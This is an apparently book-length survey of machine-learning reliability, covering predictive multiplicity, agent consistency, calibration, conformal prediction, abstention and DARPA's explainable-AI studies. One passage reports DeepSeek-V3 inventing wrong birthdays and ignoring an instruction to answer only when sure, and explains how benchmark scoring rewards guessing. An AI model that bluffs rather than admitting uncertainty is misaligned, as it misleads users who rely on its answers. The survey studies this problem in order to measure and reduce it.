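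Marx and his co-authors call this predictive multiplicity and measure it by discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if developers switched to one other model of nearly equal accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one such model. The researchers calculated both for models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, using records of 5,380 people from the COMPAS dataset compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. Among linear models at most one percentage point less accurate than the best, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%, so the prediction for nearly half the defendants depended on which of these models developers chose.

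Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets in the study. It also varied between groups within a dataset, affecting 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants in predictions of arrest for a violent crime.

These figures are worst cases, because the researchers' software searched for the rival models that disagreed most. When they fitted 1,100 models with a common statistical package, discrepancy on the COMPAS records fell to 7% and ambiguity to 10%. Even the best model was wrong about a third of the time, and less accurate models can disagree more often. Two yes-or-no models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases. More accurate models therefore reduce the problem, but whenever two of them still disagree, one of them must be wrong on that case.

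Models can also make the same yes-or-no prediction in every case and still assign different probabilities to the outcome. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model estimates a person's risk at 9.3% and another estimates it at 40.0%. With a cut-off of 50%, both models predict "no", but a judge or doctor who saw the risk estimate might well treat that person differently depending on which model produced it.

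### Running the same task again

A single language model can succeed at a request once and fail at the same request the next time. This matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser so they can carry out tasks in several steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where they could, but results still varied, partly because of rounding differences in the hardware.

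One measure of an agent's consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that solves each task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. Both have an aggregate accuracy of 80%, but a user of the second agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

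Consistency was low for all 15 models. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, while overall reliability (a combination of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models also became noticeably less accurate when the researchers rewrote the instructions in the casual style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. On GAIA, the newer models' confidence was closer to their overall success rate, but it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. These results are evidence against the idea that reliability automatically improves with accuracy, but the study covers only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, so other agents may well behave differently.

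Small changes to a request can have a similar effect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter score that requires a model to follow all ten instructions in a closely related set. On instructions about the number of words in the answer, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. If each attempt had succeeded independently with the same probability, the scores would have fallen further, to about 66% and 16%. So the models follow most versions of some instructions but not of others, which would help a user who could tell which instructions were which.

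*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons why an agent that operates a computer might succeed at a task once and then fail: randomness in the model and in the software it operates, ambiguity in the instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses each time. A user can clarify ambiguous instructions but has much less influence over the other two.

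### Whether the errors fall where people expect them

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it studied made more errors on questions that people find harder. But there was no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could count on the models to make no errors. Users therefore could not safely trust the answers to easy questions and check only the answers to hard ones.

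Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. In some language tasks, larger models are more like people. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) used garden-path sentences, which lead a reader to a wrong interpretation that the end of the sentence corrects. The larger the model, the more closely its ranking of the items by difficulty matched the human ranking. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports a similar trend across seven kinds of difficult sentence, except in one family of models.

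An overall trend can hide large exceptions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found a moderate overall match between the word puzzles that people and models find difficult. Yet more than 83% of people found the words "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each of them 98.3% of the time. The models also agreed with each other about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, though the two comparisons are not quite equivalent.

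In *The Shared Word* (2026), which uses Dutch puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the items where all three human judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those where all three were right. Its accuracy follows human difficulty quite well, but it still fails on more than half of the easiest items. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 items where all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers examined these items and could not find a single cause.

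Disagreement between people is a poor measure of how difficult a case will be for a model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combines the results of many studies in which language models grade short written answers by schoolchildren. Agreement among human graders on a question did not reliably predict how closely a model's grades would match theirs. Human graders disagree when an answer or the marking scheme is ambiguous, while models may make mistakes because of a child's spelling, which a teacher barely notices.

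*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had language models take a graduate economics exam and, separately, rate the difficulty of each problem. The models could identify the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings were barely related to their success. Adding irrelevant information to some problems lowered the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and by about 21 points on problems that a model otherwise got right at least half the time. The drop was largest on problems the models had rated easy, which a user guided by those ratings would be least likely to check.

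### How errors add up over long tasks

When an agent works through many steps, even a small error rate at each step can make the whole task likely to fail. If a task has twenty independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failure spoils the task, the agent's chance of completing it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

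In real tasks, an agent can often notice a failed step and try again, but an early mistake can also make later ones more likely. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites tests from 2024 in which OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of a standard set of block-stacking problems, but only 23.63% of larger ones that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a planning program that works by explicit rules, solved all of them. Newer models can sustain much longer chains of reasoning, so o1-preview's scores are weak evidence of current limits. They still show that a high score on short problems can greatly overstate how well a model will do on long ones.

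Carchidi draws a stronger conclusion about systems whose failures could injure people. He quotes a US National Academies report that describes the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% as "very large and essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". This is an engineering judgement that block-stacking tests can't establish. Fast Downward scored perfectly because people can describe block stacking completely in rules, which is seldom possible for a chest X-ray or a customer's complaint.

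METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how current models handle long tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't measure reliably beyond that point. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI progress, gives the same model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore makes the horizon at least five times shorter.

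That drop is steeper than it would be if errors simply built up over time. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or a little over five hours in this case. The actual 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that the risk of failure varies a good deal among tasks of similar length, and that some fairly short tasks are risky.

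## Confidence scores and statistical guarantees for single outputs

Statistical methods can estimate how likely each output is to be correct, so that users can judge single outputs without an explanation. Most classifiers already give every possible label a probability and output the label with the highest one. Engineers treat that probability as the model's confidence. If the baseball bat caption had come with a score of 30% and the jumping dog caption with 97%, a reader without the pictures would have known which one to check. This works only if the scores match how often the model is right and the reader heeds them, which people don't always do.

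### Measuring calibration

To check whether a model's scores are calibrated at every level, engineers sort outputs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The table shows this comparison for a hypothetical model and 1,000 cases.

| Average score in bin | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 552 | 92% | 3 |
| 80% | 250 | 175 | 70% | 10 |
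| 60% | 150 | 75 | 50% | 10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs. Here it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 10, or 5.8 percentage points. Perfect calibration would give zero. The ECE depends somewhat on where the engineers draw the bins, and it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, as this one is in every bin, or underconfident.

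A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores. The model in the table is right on 80.2% of the cases. If it gave every output a score of 80.2%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help its user find the 198 errors. Useful scores also have to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. AUC, which the previous section used for X-rays, can measure this too.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks became more accurate in the 2010s, but their confidence became less trustworthy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. A five-layer network with a 1998 design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%.

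Networks' overconfidence seems to come partly from how they learn. Training penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Once the network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Larger networks were more overconfident, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have proved the cause.

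Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The classifier computes a raw score for each label, then gets the probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Without scaling, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 84%, 11% and 4%. With a temperature of 2, they become 63%, 23% and 14%. Engineers pick the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit some labelled examples kept out of training.

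The labels stay in the same order, so the network makes the same errors as before, but with more realistic confidence. The 110-layer network's ECE on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.26%, and ECE ended up below 3% in all but one of 19 combinations of network and dataset. But a single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident about some kinds of case and underconfident about others. The method also assumes that new cases resemble the examples used to set the temperature. A new type of camera can be enough to break that assumption, as it was for the retinal photographs in the previous section.

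### How well language models judge their own answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on a large body of text, but not after the reinforcement learning that followed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the calibration plots for both stages.

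In free text, token probabilities depend on the wording as well as the claim. "Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer, but the model splits that answer's probability between them. Many companies also withhold their models' token probabilities. Developers can run the text through a second, open model instead, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty.

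A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from a law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely. For example, if accuracy drops by 30 points and confidence by 10, overconfidence grows by 20 points.

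To vary only the difficulty of the questions, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the real chance from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. Across the whole test, the five reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, was about 80% confident on average but right 53% of the time, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

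More recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished four-option questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

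The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score could come mostly from getting answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, it would have scored about 0.143, so its actual score shows that it was more confident when right than when wrong. However, it had almost no way to answer a quarter of the questions, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Some of its advantage may come from recognising such questions, which is useful but wouldn't help a user find the wrong answer among ten sums.

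Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's self-assessment on unsolved problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. In about 71% of pairs made up of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the model had given the settled one the higher probability (an AUC of 0.714). That is better than chance, but a mathematician who used these probabilities to decide which problems to give the model would often choose badly.

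### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed into a test for hallucinations (plausible false statements by a language model), compares the answers' meanings instead of their wording. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps. The model answers the question, say, ten times. A second program groups answers that imply each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The semantic entropy is then −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group.

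If all ten answers mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is about 0.33, and if they split five, three and two, it is about 1.03. A high value suggests that the model may be making something up. When Kalai and his co-authors asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which semantic entropy would have flagged.

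The main drawback of semantic entropy is the extra sampling. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical method that needs fewer samples, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates the entropy from the model's internal numbers. Both still have a more basic limit. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that the score depends only on the model's own answers. A model that always makes the same mistake therefore has an entropy of zero. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Taking the most common answer would not have helped, and if all ten answers had been "2", semantic entropy would not have flagged the error.

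### An 80% score describes a group

Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated, and it gives 1,000 chest X-rays a score of 80%. It is then right on 800 of them. If 750 of the X-rays show a chest drain and the model is right on 90% of those, it is right on only 50% of the other 250. A doctor who sees a score of 80% on an X-ray without a drain should therefore expect the model to be right only half the time, even though its scores are calibrated.

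The score describes all the films that received it, and the reference class problem from the previous section applies to that group too. The score is still much more informative than aggregate accuracy, because it divides the cases into finer groups based on what the model detected in each case.

### Split conformal prediction

Engineers can measure a model's calibration, but they have no guarantee that it will last. Split conformal prediction produces a range or set of answers instead of a single answer with a score, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the truth with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds for any model, however bad.

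*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, with a range that is right 90% of the time.

1. Engineers train a model on some past patients and set aside 99 others.
2. For each of the 99, they compare the model's prediction with what happened and record the size of the error.
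3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 6 mmHg, the unit of blood pressure.
4. For the new patient, the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg. The doctor tells her to expect a drop of between 6 and 18.

The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors because the new patient's own error, still unknown, brings the total to 100. If she comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than the threshold. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold's rank is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

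For a classifier, engineers can use one minus the probability of the correct label as the error. If the threshold is 0.85, the program lists every label with a probability of at least 15%. It might list only "cat" for one photograph and "cat, fox, dog" for another, and the longer list is a sign that the user should be more careful.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a formula for how much the coverage, the share of new cases in which the range contains the truth, varies from one set to another. It typically varies by about 3 percentage points with 99 patients and by about 0.3 with 9,999. A larger set doesn't help if the new patients come from a different population, because a new patient's error is then no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors.

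### Why the guarantee can't reach each person

Coverage of 90% overall can mean 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%). In the example, every patient gets a range of 6 mmHg either side of the prediction. If the model makes larger errors for patients under 25, that range will often be too narrow for them and wider than necessary for the others. Barber and colleagues point out that the range could even miss the true value for every patient under 25.

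Each patient would like a 90% chance that the range is right for someone exactly like her. Barber and colleagues credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the population. When patients differ on a continuous scale, a method that guarantees this for every possible population must produce ranges of infinite average length.

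The reason is that the data contain almost nothing about people exactly like her. Two populations could be identical except for a small group of patients so rare that none of them is in the data. The drug might lower everyone's blood pressure by 12 mmHg in the first population, but change these patients' blood pressure by a very different amount in the second. The data would look the same either way, so a method guaranteed to be right in both populations has to include both numbers in its range. The second number could be anything, so the range has no limit.

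Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude method is to use ranges that miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all those patients belong to one group of that size, the ranges miss only 5% of the group. But ranges that are right 99.5% of the time are usually very wide. Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better, again when patients differ on a continuous scale. The guarantee must hold even for groups of people with nothing in common, and one such group could contain nearly all the misses.

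Confidence scores have the same limit. The chance that a yes-or-no outcome is "yes" for a particular person is the average outcome among people exactly like her. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility proofs for such averages.

Good predictions for individuals are still possible under these theorems. If similar patients have similar outcomes, we can learn a good deal about each patient from others like her, and the ranges can improve as data accumulate. That assumption is often reasonable, but it comes from medical knowledge, and statistics can't guarantee that it holds.

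### Guarantees for chosen groups

The guarantee becomes feasible when it covers only groups chosen in advance. A hospital can set aside 99 patients under 25, compute a threshold from the model's errors on them, and do the same for each other age band. Each band then has 90% coverage. If groups overlap, as age bands and diagnoses do, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group to which a patient belongs and use the largest. The ranges stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups isn't too complex for the amount of data. A group with fewer than nine calibration patients can't support a 90% target, because the required rank is higher than the number of errors.

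Multicalibration similarly requires confidence scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. A program can achieve this by finding a group and a score level where the scores differ from the results, shifting those scores, and repeating until no large difference remains. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that this is possible for any collection of sufficiently large groups, and that the resulting predictor needs to be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

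Multicalibration would correct the 80% score for X-rays without drains only if the program could identify those X-rays. The labels in the public X-ray collection didn't record drains, so neither multicalibration nor separate thresholds could have protected the untreated patients unless something else in the data identified them.

### Declining to answer

A model can also withhold its least confident outputs and leave those cases to a person. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. In the table at the start of this section, the model makes a smaller share of errors when it answers fewer cases. If it answers all 1,000 cases, 19.8% of its answers are wrong. If it declines those in the 60% bin, it answers 85% of cases and 14.5% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only those in the 95% bin, it answers 60% of cases and 8% of its answers are wrong.

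Developers can set an error rate and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it answers and minimize the error rate. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) took the first approach with a network that labels ImageNet photographs. They could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of 2% while answering almost 60% of the test pictures. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Abstention doesn't require calibrated scores, only scores that rank right outputs above wrong ones. But the 2% is again an average over the answered cases, and someone still has to deal with the remaining cases, about 40% of the total.

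### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3, when told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, guessed anyway. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute such guesses to the two main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Nothing about a person's name predicts her birthday, so the model can know it only if it appeared in that text. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the argument goes, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid errors, but only by imitating the text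 poorly. The result therefore doesn't apply to every system. For example, a system that looked answers up in a database and declined to answer when it found none would never hallucinate.

Later training could teach a model to decline more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to make it abstain. The tenth test gives partial credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues didn't run an experiment to see whether different grading would reduce hallucinations, so it is uncertain how much of the problem this incentive explains.

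They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. The version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), recommends adding such stated penalties to existing tests. Examiners could then raise the penalty and see whether the model declines more questions, and whether the ones it declines are those it would have got wrong.

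## The claim that explanation restores trust, and how it is tested

A confidence score indicates how much a user should doubt an output, but it gives her nothing to check against her own knowledge. An explanation might give her something to check. If she can see which features led a classifier to its label, she may notice that they are the wrong ones. DARPA based its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) research programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, on this hope.

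David Gunning, who created the programme, presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), list questions that trouble users of learned models, among them "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme was meant for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who has to pick out the false alarms among the items it flags, or an operator who decides which missions to give a drone.

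DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust here means calibrated trust. Members of the programme's psychology team argue in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) that an explanation should increase trust only where trust is justified.

### A chain of three claims

A user's mental model is her own idea of how the system works and where it fails. The programme's reasoning is roughly that an explanation makes this model more accurate, that a more accurate model makes her trust appropriate, and that appropriate trust lets her and the system make better decisions together.

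Each step is a separate empirical claim, and any of them could fail. One example is the network that detected collapsed lungs much better when the X-ray showed a chest drain. Suppose each of its results comes with a heat map of the regions that influenced it most. A doctor may learn nothing from the map, because the drain lies close to the collapsed lung and a bright patch there suggests that the network has found the disease. She may realise that the network relies on drains but overreact by ignoring all its results, including the good ones. Or she may doubt exactly the right results but gain nothing, because she can't read those X-rays any better herself.

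The heat map may also simply reassure her, which would raise her trust without improving her mental model.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) includes the psychology team's diagram of the process. The user may start with trust or mistrust, which should give way to appropriate trust. The process is not a single chain, because a separate arrow leads directly from the user's mental model to performance. Gunning and Aha write that the system's recommendations and the user's mental model "may enable, or decrease, user task performance", so the programme treated the benefit as something to test.

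### Eleven teams and three strategies

DARPA chose eleven teams to develop explainable systems. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. One of its members, William Clancey, had discovered the limits of MYCIN's explanations decades earlier. He lists the team's work on his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. The US Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation.

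The development teams drew on three strategies. In one of these, "deep explanation", researchers alter a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or they train a second network to explain the first one's decisions in words. A programme update, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), describes a system that labels a bird a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha note that a second network could learn to write explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network uses, so an explanation could describe the bird accurately but give the wrong reason for the label.

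In the "interpretable models" strategy, researchers train models whose structure people can follow, such as lists of if-then rules fitted to data. In "model induction", they leave the original model unchanged, feed it many inputs and fit a simpler model to its outputs. LIME, which the next section describes, works this way.

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's slides include a graph with deep neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. He labels the graph "notional", so the techniques' positions are not measurements. The programme aimed to give developers better options across the whole range.

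Results from the programme complicated this assumption. The retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence that explainability can improve performance. Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, gives an example in his slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Guided Zoom compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it acquired in training, and can correct the decision. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Explanation tools can evidently help correct a neural network, but the network is still opaque, and a model simple enough for a person to follow might do worse on the same pictures.

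### What studies measure

Gunning and Aha argue that software can't measure how well an explanation works, because that depends on what the explanation does for people. Researchers therefore have to run experiments with human participants, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that very few earlier papers on explanation methods included such studies.

DARPA's evaluation plan had people perform a task under four conditions: using the explainable system with no explanations, with partial explanations, and with full explanations, and using the best available system that was not explainable. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing the explainable system and its explanations with the best ordinary system shows whether they are worth having, since a team may have given up some accuracy to make its model explainable.

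The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of conditions. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, treat the user's satisfaction, her understanding, the appropriateness of her trust and reliance, and the performance of person and system together as different things to measure. For a system that recommends decisions, the main measures are these:

- Stated trust is what users report, usually as a rating on a scale.
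- Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the AI's recommendation.
- Overreliance, as a rate, is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the user follows.
- Underreliance, as a rate, is the share of its right recommendations that she rejects.
- Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.
- Prediction of the model's behaviour is how often the user can say in advance what the AI will do.

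Only joint accuracy, meaning the accuracy of the user and the system together, measures the final outcome. Asking users to predict the system's output tests their mental model of it, but they can predict an output without knowing whether it is right. In one study that Turek describes, the explanations were example X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify a collapsed lung.

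### A worked example

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no recommendations on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Users first work without explanations, then with them. The last column shows what a useful explanation might achieve.

| | No explanations | With explanations | With useful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 16 | 19 | 8 |
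| Agreement | 92% | 98% | 84% |
| Overreliance | 80% | 95% | 40% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% | 5% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% | 88% |

With only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Without explanations, users follow 76 right recommendations and reject 4 wrong ones, so they are correct 80 times. With explanations, they follow 79 right recommendations and reject 1 wrong one, so they are still correct 80 times. They follow the AI more often, and would probably report more trust in it, but they make just as many mistakes. In the last column, they follow 76 right recommendations and reject 12 wrong ones, so they are correct 88 times.

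Measuring success by agreement would rank the three columns in the wrong order, because users agree with the system least in the column where they do best. Joint accuracy improves only if the number of right recommendations users follow rises by more than the number of wrong ones. In the middle column both numbers rise by three, so joint accuracy does not improve.

Higher joint accuracy doesn't prove that users have learned to spot errors, either. Suppose a user rejects ten recommendations out of 100 at random, when the AI is right on 80. On average she rejects eight right ones and two wrong ones, and scores 72 + 2, or 74. If an explanation leads her to follow every recommendation, her score rises to 80, though she is no better at telling right from wrong. A study should also compare joint accuracy with the AI's accuracy on its own. A score of 88 can't come from blind agreement, which would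 yield only 80.

The calculation is less favourable when there are more than two possible answers, because a user may correctly reject a label but replace it with another wrong one.

### Agents that had memorised their moves

Researchers at Charles River Analytics, a US research company, and two universities ran into a problem before they had any explanations to test (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*). They trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The researchers wanted explanations of the form "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on if the enemy had not been there".

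Druce and colleagues' software couldn't produce sensible explanations for a game-playing agent. After much debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was the agent itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere, and each time the score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for choosing a move. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of the room because the script says so and has no idea what he would do in a different play.

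They call such actions "fundamentally unexplainable". That seems too strong, since "it memorised this move" is a true explanation and would warn a user not to rely on the agent in new situations. But it doesn't give a reason for any particular move. The failed attempt to explain the agent's actions did reveal a weakness that the game score had hidden, though this helped the developers rather than users.

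The team's main user study supports the causal chain. Participants defended a base in the strategy game StarCraft II with two groups of soldiers, and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks, for example when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. After seeing explanations, participants had better mental models and better results. They made better decisions about when to use the AI, and some even lured enemies out of the quarter where it would fail. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

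The setting helped because the planted failures followed short rules that a player could learn from an explanation and act on. Few failures of real models follow such simple rules, and someone using a chest X-ray network can't move a patient into a category the network handles well. The participants also had a tutorial and read explanations aloud with an experimenter before they explored on their own.

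Even so, wrong mental models persisted. Some participants saw a few failures and declared the AI terrible. Several described it as a person who was "scared of the big enemies". Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way.

### No clear winner

Margaret Burnett's group at Oregon State University compared types of explanation in a study of 124 people, reported in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Participants watched an AI make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game where it chose which quarter of the map to attack. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight what the AI is focusing on. A third saw bars showing how much reward of each type the AI expected from each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Participants predicted what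 the AI would do before every decision, and at the end they described how the AI worked.

Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than those who saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's decisions more than the saliency maps did, but in every group success varied widely from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice. The combined explanation would have looked more successful if the study had collected only the written descriptions.

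The researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because it had no coherent model of the game. They built another agent that planned by predicting later stages of the game. In a small study, 11 people who saw its predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from 11 people given an agent with no model of the future.

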